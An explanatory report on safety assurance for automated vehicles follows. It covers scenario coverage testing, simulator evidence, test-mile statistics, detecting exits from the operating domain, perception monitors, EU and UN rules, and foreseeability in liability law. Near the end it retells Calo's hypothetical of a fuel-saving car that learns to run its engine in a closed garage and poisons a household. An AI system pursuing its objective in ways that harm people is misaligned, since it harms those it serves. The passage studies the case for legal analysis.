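
*Pairwise testing* reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every value of each attribute appear with every value of every other attribute in at least one test. The six attributes form 15 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, for 240 in all. A single test covers 15 of them, one for each pair of attributes. Covering even one pair of attributes takes 16 tests, and the smallest known set that covers all the pairs has 19. Engineers call such a set a *covering array*.

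Pairwise testing can find many faults because they need only two conditions to coincide. But the shuttle's fault on the wet hill needs four: a wet surface, the 8% slope, a speed of 40 km/h and a view of only 24 m. Those four attributes have 256 combinations of values, and twenty tests can include at most 20 of them. Unless somebody already suspects the hill, the set has about an 8% chance of containing the dangerous combination, which is only slightly better than twenty tests drawn at random.

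Testing every group of three values takes 64 tests here, and every group of four takes at least 256. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines testing groups of two or three values with other requirements. Engineers select classes of situation and run a minimum number of tests in each. They also test every continuous quantity at least once at each end of each interval, and at any point in between where safety changes abruptly. These requirements help with the hill, because all four dangerous values are extremes and an engineer who tests extremes will probably try them together. They help less with a camera that loses pedestrians in moderately low sun against a pale wall, because none of those conditions is extreme.

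An older measure of coverage, used in programming, is the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have run. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes it in a review of existing approaches. This measure is of little use for a learned driving model, which runs largely the same code whether the camera shows a child or an empty street. A more useful technique is *metamorphic testing*, which PRISSMA, a French research project, includes among its methods for ensuring minimum coverage. The tester changes something that should make no difference, such as the colour of a pedestrian's coat, and checks that the vehicle still brakes.

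### Why a coverage percentage depends on the intervals

Speed and rainfall are continuous, so engineers have to divide them into intervals to measure coverage. *WM-Cov* (2026), a proposal for judging tests in simulators built on AI models, defines coverage of one attribute as the share of its intervals that the tests reached. Suppose the shuttle's engineers ran tests at 5, 15, 25 and 35 km/h. The same tests cover 100% of the speed range with intervals of 10 km/h, 50% with intervals of 5 km/h and 10% with intervals of 1 km/h.

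The effect multiplies across attributes, so halving the intervals of all six turns 4,096 combinations into 262,144. Even a fine grid can miss something, and *Navigating Dimensionality through State Machines in Automotive System Validation* (2024) raises this problem for grids with fixed steps. In the example of the pedestrian behind the van, the result changes between 32 and 34 km/h, and a grid with steps of 5 km/h may have no test in that range. It is better to put more tests where the outcome changes quickly, but engineers find those places partly by testing.

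A single overall score adds another choice. The *WM-Cov* formula combines average coverage of single attributes with coverage of pairs:

*overall coverage = α × (single attributes) + (1 − α) × (pairs)*

The user sets α, the weight given to single values rather than pairs, between 0 and 1. If the tests cover every single value but only 40% of the pairs, an α of 0.9 gives a coverage score of 94% and an α of 0.5 gives 70%. A manufacturer that can choose the intervals, the weights and the target can reach almost any target. An assessor should therefore ask why the manufacturer chose those intervals, and whether it chose them before it saw the results.

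Even a correctly calculated coverage of 100% is relative to a list of scenarios. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) tried their metrics on more than 200,000 scenarios taken from driving data and found that 100% was achievable under certain conditions. They left open how to measure whether the driving data were complete. If no recording car met a horse, horses will be missing from both the tests and the list engineers use to measure coverage.

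More driving may not fill the gap quickly. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* notes that randomly chosen routes are unlikely to cover roundabouts well, and horses are rarer still. Regulators have partly addressed this with fixed lists of scenarios. DGITM (2025), the French ministry's guidance on scenarios, describes about ten "essential" scenarios that every system must face, and also aims to cover the widest possible range of foreseeable situations. A short list gives all manufacturers a common minimum, but it also renews the temptation to tune systems to the list.

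### When a simulator counts as evidence

Most of the test runs used to show coverage will probably come from a simulator, because testers cannot set up thousands of wet hills on a track. Suppose the shuttle's tests cover all 1,000 classes of situation in its domain, but 950 of them were reached only in the simulator. The evidence for those 950 is no more reliable than the simulator.

The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to demonstrate what the simulator is for, that it is valid for the scenario in question, and that its results agree with physical tests. For the shuttle, engineers might first check the tyre model against measured grip, the brake model against measured delay, and the scanner model against recordings made in rain. They would then run the same concrete scenarios on the track and in the simulator and compare the stopping distances. The comparison is much stronger evidence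 if they set the acceptable difference in advance and left some track runs out of the data used to tune the simulator, because a simulator tuned to a set of measurements will naturally agree with them.

A simulator can match real runs well on average and still have a dangerous error. Suppose it uses the correct grip value for dry roads but 0.45 instead of 0.40 for wet ones. Nine in ten of the comparison runs are on dry roads, where the simulator is almost perfect. On the wet 8% slope at 40 km/h, the simulated shuttle stops in 22.6 m, within the 24 m it can see. The real shuttle needs 25.2 m and hits the person beyond the bend. More simulated runs would not help, because they would all use the same wrong grip value.

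Physical tests should therefore focus on situations where the simulator's result is close to the limit or matters most to the safety case. Engineers can also vary the simulator's uncertain inputs. If the shuttle passes at a grip of 0.45 and fails at 0.40, the result is not usable until someone measures the road's grip.

According to guidance from the University of York, methods like simulation can show how a system reacts to known triggering conditions (circumstances that make it misbehave even though nothing is broken), but are less suited to arguing that it will withstand unknown ones. A simulator contains only the effects that someone built into it or that were in its training data. The guidance concludes that some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary.

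According to Sidley, under the draft GTR authorities evaluate whether the test environments are suitable and may require demonstrations, audits or further tests in addition to documents. The rules are not finished. A Commission outlook from October on credibility and testing, listed among recent UN papers in GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026), includes the generation of evidence among the matters that need further consideration.

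### What test miles can prove

Driving on real roads avoids the simulator's errors and can turn up situations that nobody listed. Its weakness is that serious crashes are rare.

Suppose deaths occur independently, at a constant rate of *λ* per mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is *e*^(−*λn*). To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

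*e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n*

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests would be less than 5%. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound.

NHTSA put the US road death rate for 2024 at about 1.2 per 100 million vehicle miles. To bring the upper bound on its death rate down to that level, a system has to drive 3 / 0.000000012 = 250 million miles without a death. A company whose system has driven one million miles without a death has only shown that the system is unlikely to be more than 250 times as deadly as the average. If one death occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n* and the required distance to 395 million miles.

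Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation in 2016 in *Driving to Safety*, which *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) still cites. They used the death rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

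Showing that a system is *better* than the average driver takes longer still. Over 5 billion miles, average driving at the 2024 rate would lead to 60 deaths. A system that is 20% safer would lead to 48, though chance would typically shift that number by about 7 either way, so even 5 billion miles (8 billion km) might not be enough to show that it is safer. *Navigating Dimensionality* cites estimates of 2 to 11 billion km for validation by road testing, and gives this as a reason to test by scenario.

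At 200 km a day for 350 days a year, one shuttle would need more than 5,700 years to cover 250 million miles. The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes motorways, night driving and drunk drivers. Driving through a town by day at up to 40 km/h may well cause fewer deaths per mile, and showing that the shuttle matches a lower rate would take even more miles. The formula holds only if the miles driven resemble future use and the system stays the same, so after a large software update it is unclear how many of the earlier miles still count.

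#### Importance sampling

Engineers can make rare events common in a simulator and then correct the results, a method called *importance sampling*. Suppose that someone steps out at close range in one of every 10,000 pedestrian encounters, and that the shuttle hits 1% of these people and nobody else. That is one collision per million encounters, so an engineer who simulates ordinary traffic needs about 100 million encounters to see 100 collisions. If she simulates only the close-range cases, she needs about 10,000 runs, and she divides the resulting collision rate by 10,000 to get the rate in real traffic. More generally, she weights each run by its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the simulation.

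The method avoids 99.99% of the runs, but the figure of one in 10,000 still has to come from observing real roads. If the true figure is three in 10,000, the real collision rate is three times the estimate, and more runs will not reveal the error. The method also concentrates the runs in the most dangerous cases, where the simulator may have had the fewest physical checks. The estimate leaves out any situation that nobody put into the simulation, however often it happens on real roads.

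#### Less severe events

Testers can also count events more common than deaths. If injury crashes are a hundred times as frequent, 2.5 million miles without one give as much assurance about injuries as 250 million miles without a death give about deaths. Near misses are more frequent still, so engineers can learn from them within weeks.

There is some evidence that such signals are informative. In an October 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission reported tests of several indicators on SHRP2, a large US record of everyday driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832.

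But those were human drivers. Estimating deaths from near misses requires knowing the ratio between them, which could be different for an automated system. Such a system might keep a safe distance from the car in front and almost never brake hard, yet fail to detect an overturned lorry. It could then have very few near misses before its first fatal crash. Frequent minor events are good evidence of a problem, but their absence is much weaker evidence that the rare severe ones are under control.

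### Who runs the tests in an EU approval

The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to show that putting the system into service will not raise risk compared with manually driven vehicles, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. By the arithmetic above, few manufacturers could do enough test driving before the first sale to show this for deaths. They therefore have to rely mostly on simulation and argument, and the authority has to decide how much of that to check.

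Ciuffo and colleagues describe the process the Joint Research Centre expects, in which the manufacturer carries out most of the tests. The authority examines the evidence for coverage, suitability and robustness, samples it, agrees the test parameters, and chooses which tests to watch or run itself. It must include some physical tests but can decide how many. It also introduces faults, for example by feeding false signals to an electrical unit, and checks whether the system reacts as predicted in the safety concept.

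The regulation groups a minimum set of tests under ten headings, seven for track tests and three for road tests. Scenarios outside the vehicle's ODD are excluded. Simulation may supplement these tests but not replace them, and the authority must approve a simulator before the manufacturer uses it in the approval procedure. The guidance does not cover the principles for judging a simulator's credibility, which are in a separate part of the regulation.

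The guidance seems more lenient than the law on one point. Under the regulation, the authority "shall conduct or shall witness at least the following tests". Ciuffo and colleagues read the list as applying to all the tests in the approval, most of which the manufacturer runs, and the authority selects some to attend. That is probably realistic, given how few people an authority can send to a test track, but it means that some of the minimum tests may take place without anyone independent present. The guidance is voluntary, and the regulation prevails where the two conflict. The guidance also predates the March 2026 amendment.

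The regulation requires the manufacturer to satisfy the authority that the vehicle is under safe control even in conditions inside the ODD that nobody tested. The 3.8 m roundabout from the HORIBA MIRA example would be one such condition if the ODD included it.

A similar approach applies to location. The manufacturer must supply evidence that the system obeys the traffic rules of every member state in its ODD, but the authority need not test in each one. If the manufacturer adds a location to the ODD, the approval has to change too, possibly with further tests. This looks stricter than the UN wording of July 2026, under which a new area might need no change to the ODD. Once the approval covers a location, Ciuffo and colleagues see no need to test again whether the system can drive safely there. A town may still ask the shuttle's operator to show that the transport service as a whole is safe,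 as long as its requests do not repeat or contradict the EU requirements.

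## How a system detects that it is leaving its domain

The test evidence applies only while the shuttle is inside its domain. On a track, an engineer knows how hard it is raining because she set the sprinklers, but in service the software has to estimate the rainfall from sensor readings, early enough to act on it.

The EU regulation on EUR-Lex requires the system to recognise the limits of its ODD, detect when a condition no longer holds, and anticipate exits. The conditions it must recognise include rain, snow, fog, light, time of day and lane markings. At the boundary, it must warn any operator and perform a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which ends with the vehicle stopped in a *minimal risk condition* (called a *mitigated risk condition* in the UN texts). The UK government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* also calls for vehicles to have strategies ready for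 when they risk exceeding their limits.

### A cloudburst on the loop

Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 40 km/h when a cloudburst pushes rainfall above the shuttle's limit of 2.5 mm/h. The windscreen sensor averages ten seconds of readings so spray from a passing lorry does not trigger it. The software then checks the result against the laser scanner's current range. When the software triggers a stop, the nearest lay-by is 300 m ahead.

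| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the rain | 10 s | 111 m |
| Compare it with the limit and confirm | 5 s | 56 m |
| Choose a stopping place | 1 s | 11 m |
| Slow to 20 km/h, drive to the lay-by and stop | 52 s | 300 m |
| Total | 68 s | 478 m |

Even though everything has worked, the shuttle has spent more than a minute outside its domain. If it stopped in the lane instead, braking at 2.4 m/s², the EU's normal limit for vehicles with standing passengers, it would spend about 21 seconds and travel about 204 m outside the domain. Measuring and deciding take up 16 of those seconds, so braking at 4 m/s², the most the regulation lets a minimal risk manoeuvre aim for, would save less than two seconds. On the wet 8% hill, the tyres can deliver only about 3.1 m/s².

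If the rain builds by 0.5 mm/h each minute, the lower working limit of 1.5 mm/h gives the shuttle two minutes' warning, which is plenty. If the rain goes from nothing to 20 mm/h in a minute, the shuttle gets three seconds' warning, so it needs a forecast for sudden rain. With stopping places every kilometre and an average speed of 20 km/h, the shuttle takes three minutes to get from one to the next. The dispatcher could hold it at each stopping place unless the weather radar looks clear for the next three minutes plus the radar's own delay.

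Some cloudbursts will get past both measures. The manufacturer therefore needs evidence that the shuttle can drive safely in heavy rain for about a minute, even though heavy rain is outside its ODD.

When rain hovers around the limit, the shuttle may switch rapidly between driving and stopping. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that a system near a boundary could cross it many times without detecting the crossings, and gives a fixed switching point as a possible cause of rapid switching. Engineers can reduce this switching by setting the restart threshold lower than the stopping threshold. For example, the shuttle might stop at 2.5 mm/h and start again only after ten minutes below 1.5 mm/h. The EU regulation follows a similar principle, allowing the vehicle to leave its stopped state only when self-checks or an operator have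 confirmed that the cause has gone.

### Strange images inside the domain and ordinary ones outside it

Software can compare rainfall, speed and location with a table of limits. But a neural network that recognises pedestrians also tends to be less reliable on images unlike those it was trained on, and nobody has written down that limit. *Out-of-distribution detection* is the search for such inputs.

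An image can be unusual even when the shuttle is well inside its domain. For example, a man in a carnival costume two metres wide might cross the road on a dry June afternoon. The table lists pedestrians as permitted and every other row is satisfied, but the training data may contain nothing like him.

The shuttle can also leave its operating domain while its camera images still look familiar. On a sunny January morning at 1 °C, the image resembles thousands in the training set and the network handles it well, but the temperature is below the shuttle's 3 °C limit and there may be ice in the shade. A thermometer detects this, but an image monitor probably does not.

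*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains the mismatch by treating the trained model as an approximation of the ODD that covers parts of it poorly. Its example of an input entirely outside the ODD is a Chinese traffic sign encountered by a vehicle developed for Europe.

### Three monitors on a landing aircraft

A network can also be wrong about a familiar image. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a third class of monitor to the two above, the *out-of-model-scope* monitor, which examines the network's internal values or its output for signs of an error.

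They tried one monitor of each class on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against a permitted approach, which allowed, for example, no more than 10° of roll. The out-of-distribution monitor measured four properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected the image if any of them was extreme compared with the training set. The third monitor compared values from one of the network's last layers with those the layer had produced during correct detections.

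The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The network made errors on 20.2% of them by a strict standard of accuracy. The first two columns of results below are shares of all images, and the last column is calculated from the researchers' figures.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Good images rejected | Error rate among images let through |
|---|---|---|---|
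| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half the errors, which the researchers cite as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But they also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that share at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The network was therefore only slightly more reliable on the images that got through than on the full set. The first two monitors are designed to reject unsuitable conditions and unfamiliar images, whether or not the network can cope with them, rather than to predict errors.

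In a second experiment, the researchers added blur, noise, fog and other disturbances to the images but left the position data unchanged, so the domain monitor had nothing to detect. In the heaviest fog, the network was wrong on 29.3% of images. The out-of-distribution monitor caught almost all of these errors, but it also rejected nearly all the images the network had got right. With a medium "frosted" blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of all images, and the same monitor caught errors on only 6.0% of all images. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of all images, and the out-of-model-scope monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of all images. The researchers conclude that systems with such monitors are not yet available often enough for safety-critical use.

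#### Combining conditions with uncertainty

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine the weather and the detection network's own uncertainty in one estimate for a self-parking car. They start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace its possible causes back to measurable conditions such as rain, fog, light and speed. They then turn this analysis into a *Bayesian network*, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities. They estimate the detection network's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much its answers vary.

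When the car's sensors detect rain, the software, which is a proof of concept, enters "rainy" into the Bayesian network and recalculates how far to trust the detector. The same detector output can therefore get a lower trust score in rain than in sunshine. This seems more useful than only classifying the car as inside or outside its domain, but experts typically supply the initial probabilities, and if they underestimate the effect of rain, the score will be too high whenever it rains.

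The researchers also used simulation results to redraw the domain's limits automatically. As printed, two of the resulting rules overlap, so for some combinations of light and visibility, one puts a car travelling at 60 km/h in dry weather inside the domain and the other puts it outside. Checking the written domain with a solver would find this conflict.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one minute in 1,000 lies outside the domain. A monitor raises an alarm in 99% of those minutes, and in 1% of the minutes inside the domain. The probability that an alarm is real is

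*(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09*

In 100,000 minutes of service, the monitor detects 99 of the 100 minutes spent outside the domain and raises 999 false alarms. Only about 9% of its alarms are correct, because the system spends far more time inside the domain than outside it.

A shuttle that runs ten hours a day and stops at every alarm would make about six needless stops a day and one justified stop about every two days. The dispatcher may well start clearing alarms without looking. Stopping also carries risks, such as falls among standing passengers and rear-end collisions. With 1,098 stops for 99 real exits, stopping at every alarm reduces the overall risk only if a stop is less than about one-eleventh as dangerous as driving on through a real exit.

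Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would make half the alarms real. Another option is to wait for alarms in two successive minutes, which would make about 91% of them real if the monitor's mistakes were independent. The mistakes often won't be independent, because mud on a sensor lasts more than a minute. Waiting also adds a minute to the cloudburst timeline.

A milder first response is probably better. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) reviews work on vehicles that reduce their performance as a limit approaches, instead of switching straight from normal driving to a stop. The shuttle could slow to 20 km/h at the first alarm and stop only if the alarm persists. It would then need 7.7 m instead of 25.2 m to stop for a pedestrian on the wet 8% hill, and a false alarm would delay its passengers by a minute or two. Slowing down works well for rain, but it helps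 much less if the cameras no longer detect pedestrians, because the shuttle does not brake for someone it fails to detect, even at low speed.

### Whether the stopped vehicle is safe

Connected Places Catapult, a UK innovation centre, describes a controlled stop as the generally expected response to leaving the ODD. But if the shuttle stops in its lane on the wet hill, just past one of the bends where drivers can see only 24 m ahead, a car following at 40 km/h would hit it, because a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 36 m to stop.

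According to proposed UNECE guidance, the performance requirements in the UN rules specify when a vehicle must stop, but not where or how it gets there. Under the guidance, the vehicle should be stationary with the parking brake on, and could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking space. China's mandatory standard GB 44721, published in July 2026 and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, is more specific. It requires level 4 vehicles to stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in the current lane, depending on how severe the failure is.

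Draft BSI guidance treats the manoeuvre and the stopping place as one choice, with the aim of minimising total risk. For the shuttle, the choice is between driving another 300 m to the lay-by in heavy rain and stopping in the lane behind a blind bend. The lay-by is very likely safer if the scanners still work, but if the shuttle is stopping because they have failed, the lane may be the better choice.

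In September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a paper on these end states, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. It raised open questions about how to define a mitigated risk condition, how to assess its risk, whether to deactivate the driving feature afterwards, and what duties follow the stop. It discussed several reasons for stopping, including collisions, faults, remote termination, ODD exits and a person's failure to take over. A single rule for all of these would be awkward, because the shuttle could reasonably wait out a cloudburst and carry on, whereas after a collision someone should inspect it first.

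The definition also affects what regulators learn. SAE noted in an April 2026 proposal on GlobalAutoRegs that manufacturers need not report a vehicle that reaches a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, or one that conflicts with other traffic on the way. The regulation does not define "unsafe place". The shuttle behind the bend would therefore not count as a failed fallback, although other reporting duties might apply if another car hit it.

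If there is time, a car with a person on board can hand control to that person instead of stopping. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC have proposed that the system go straight to a mitigated risk condition when there is too little time for a handover. For vehicles that depend on remote help, the UK has suggested considering requirements for what the system does when that help does not arrive. Such requirements would apply, for example, when a shuttle's dispatcher is busy with other shuttles during a storm.

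### What an auditor can check

Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, use the response to an ODD exit as their worked example of a safety argument. They repeat a warning from earlier work that engineers who gather evidence before writing the argument tend to build it around whatever evidence they have. A shuttle company will have thousands of hours of driving in fine weather, which provide good evidence about false alarms but almost no evidence about missed exits.

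To check the detection rate, an auditor can compare the shuttle's alarms with an independent rain gauge beside the route. If the shuttle is outside its domain for one minute in 1,000, that adds up to about 210 minutes a year. If those minutes fell in 15 storms and the monitor detected all 15, the auditor could be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 18% of storms. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% would take about 300 storms without a miss, so most of the evidence has to come from tests with sprinklers and replayed sensor recordings. The auditor should also check whether a false alarm rate is per minute or per image. A rate of 1% per minute is a nuisance, but at ten images a second, 1% per image means a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

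Reaction times are easier to check. The EU regulation requires the system to record the position and the time, accurate to one second, when it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre and when the vehicle comes to a stop. The auditor can work out the last part of the cloudburst timeline from these records, but needs the rain gauge for the first 16 seconds.

A missed exit is the hardest error to find. The 2022 EU text does not include leaving the ODD in its list of events to be recorded, so a shuttle that drives through a storm without detecting it may leave no record of the mistake. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain* warns that if a fault then occurs, the vehicle's ability to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre could depend on luck. An auditor can ask for a track test of this case, in which engineers turn on sprinklers, feed the rain monitor a false "dry" signal, disable one laser scanner and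 check whether the shuttle still stops safely.

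## What "reasonably foreseeable" means

An engineer planning that track test could keep adding problems, such as a burst tyre or a loose horse. The law has to limit what a maker must prepare for, and it mostly does so with the phrase "reasonably foreseeable", which means what a careful maker should expect and provide for. Legal texts and standards apply this idea to the conditions a product will meet, the ways people will misuse it, the harm that may follow and the product's own behaviour. Some arguments about liability for AI go wrong because they switch from one of these to another.

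### Conditions, misuse, harm and behaviour

UN Regulation No. 157, the earlier rule on lane-keeping, forbids the active system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", as reproduced on the legal website Lexploria. "Preventable" means that a skilled and attentive driver could avoid them. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, take "foreseeable" to describe the traffic situations that lead to collisions, because developers can design for situations.

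*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, also applies the phrase to conditions. The system must cope with "all reasonably foreseeable critical traffic scenarios" in its ODD. The definition of critical scenarios includes unexpected conditions with "an exceptionally low probability of occurrence", so in EU law an event can be very improbable and still reasonably foreseeable.

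ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), is the main engineering text on misuse. It defines misuse as use in a way that the manufacturer or service provider did not intend. *Direct* misuse can help cause the hazardous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway feature in a town and the car ignores a stop sign. *Indirect* misuse doesn't change the system's behaviour but makes an accident harder to avoid or more severe. ISO's examples are a driver who falls asleep when he should be supervising, and a passenger who unbuckles her seat belt.

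The ISO standard excludes alterations to the system and deliberate actions that clearly violate its intended use. This boundary is hard to draw. A driver may well be acting deliberately when using a motorway feature in town, yet ISO counts this as misuse that the maker should consider. Hanging a weight on the steering wheel to defeat the hand sensor is probably excluded, although the practice was common enough by 2018 for NHTSA to order one seller of such weights to stop.

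The EU AI Act (2024) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse more broadly, as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The definition has no exception for deliberate acts, so the steering-wheel weight could qualify. Providers of high-risk AI systems must evaluate the risks of such misuse. This duty does not apply directly to cars, but the Commission must take it into account when it writes new vehicle rules. An expert group convened by the Commission had already recommended designing automated vehicles to account for "deliberate or inadvertent misuse", according to *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), a report from the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency.

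Negligence law applies foreseeability to harm. In the *Wagon Mound* case (1961), a ship's crew spilled furnace oil in Sydney Harbour, and it caught fire and damaged a wharf. The Privy Council held that the defendants were not liable for the fire because they could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. Since then, defendants in English negligence law have been liable only for kinds of damage that a reasonable person would have foreseen. But a defendant is not negligent merely because harm was foreseeable. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman in the road outside the ground. Balls had left the ground about six times in thirty years, so the club could foresee another, but the House of Lords found no negligence because the chance of injury was so small.

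The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive deals with the behaviour of the product itself. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products, including software, placed on the market after that date. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judging this must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm that this behaviour causes, so only the user's conduct has to be foreseeable.

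### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 addresses accidents in which nothing is broken. For example, a camera may work as specified and still fail to detect a pedestrian in low sun. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. For the shuttle, the four classes might contain the following.

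| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Following a bus on a dry, level road | A person beyond the bend on the wet hill |
| Unknown | A brass band crossing the road, which nobody considered but for which the shuttle would stop | Low sun against a pale wall, before anyone discovers that the camera loses pedestrians there |

*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that a scenario is hazardous if it causes hazardous behaviour. Whether a scenario is hazardous therefore depends on the vehicle as well as the road, and a shuttle with better brakes might handle the wet hill safely. Engineers deal with known hazards by redesigning the system, restricting its use or showing that the remaining risk is low enough. They test to find unknown hazards, which then become known. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the method as reducing the unknown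 hazardous class until no unreasonable risk remains.

It is hard to know when that point has arrived. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that the size of each class represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A team that finds 900 of 1,000 unknown hazards may have left most of the danger in place if the other 100 are common or severe. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but gives no measure of the hazardous class's size.

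For unknown scenarios, the evidence has to be statistical. If the developer's target is less than one hazardous behaviour in 10,000 hours, the 3/*n* rule requires about 30,000 hours of representative driving with no hazardous behaviour. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes in its summary of the standard that the developer should also check after release whether the estimate was right.

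*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) makes the more basic criticism that the standard's definition of a hazard uses the term "hazardous behaviour", which neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines. Both standards also define unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", so engineers cannot determine from the standard alone when the risk is low enough to stop.

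In this scheme, a hazard the developer has not found is "unknown", but it is still legally foreseeable if a careful developer would have found it. The shuttle's manufacturer did not know about the horse missing from its table, but would have learned of it by asking a local riding school. A developer that follows the standard also expects unknown hazards to exist, which is why it looks for them.

### The argument from unpredictability

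Some lawyers have argued that learned behaviour could escape liability. In its simplest form, the argument is:

1. A maker is liable only for harm that it could foresee.
2. Nobody could have predicted the particular action of a system that learned its behaviour.
3. So the maker is not liable for the harm that the action caused.

Curtis Karnow, later a judge in California, made an early argument of this type in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996). He expected programs to interact across networks in ways nobody had planned, leaving courts unable to identify a responsible cause. He proposed an insurance register, to which developers would submit a program for certification and pay a premium based on its risk. The register would compensate victims regardless of fault. In *The Application of Traditional Tort Theory to Embodied Machine Intelligence* (2016), he argued that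 foreseeability is central to both negligence and strict liability, so neither would probably be enough to make sellers liable for truly autonomous robots, which by his definition did not include the drones of the time.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, uses the term "emergence" for robots' capacity to do things that nobody specified. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), he observed that designers want this capacity because it can be useful, but that it can also cause unexpected harm. He worried that there would be victims but nobody the law could blame.

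#### Whether liability requires foresight

The first premise is broadly true of negligence but not of strict liability, under which a claimant need not show that the maker was careless. Under the EU directive, the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The maker has a defence if it shows that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, though member states may remove this defence.

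The defence probably helps makers of learned systems less than it seems to. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused it to a bottler whose mineral-water bottle had exploded. The bottler knew that inspection could miss fine cracks in some reused bottles, and the court held that this made the danger known, even if nobody could tell which bottles were cracked. The maker of a driving model is in a similar position if it knows that the model sometimes misses pedestrians but not which ones it will miss.

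The premise is closer to correct under American law. Product liability there is strict for manufacturing defects, such as a badly welded axle. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, the test for a design defect is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the "foreseeable risks of harm". A claim about a learned driving model that works as its maker designed it would usually be a design claim.

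#### Whether the maker had to predict the action

The second premise is often true, but courts rarely require that much. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in, causing an explosion. The House of Lords held the defendants liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

The same reasoning covers most crashes by automated vehicles. The maker cannot predict when its car will mistake a particular cyclist for a signpost, but it can predict that a car which misclassifies things will sometimes hit people, and it may have a good estimate of how often. After the test of the runway-detection network, further errors were foreseeable, even though nobody could have predicted which images it would get wrong. The argument fails in these cases because its first premise, if true, concerns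 the *kind* of harm, whereas its second concerns the exact event.

Calo imagines a harder case in *Is the Law Ready for Driverless Cars?* (2018). A hybrid car is designed to save fuel and has some freedom to experiment. It learns that it runs more efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its petrol engine overnight in a closed garage and kills the household with carbon monoxide. Its designers had expected collisions and empty fuel tanks, but not poisoning. Calo thinks collisions are an easy case for the law but this one is not, because even strict liability usually covers only the category of harm that makes an activity dangerous. For example, in 1954 the Supreme Court of Washington State refused compensation to a farmer whose mink, frightened by nearby blasting, had killed their young. The blasters would have been strictly liable for the usual damage from explosions.

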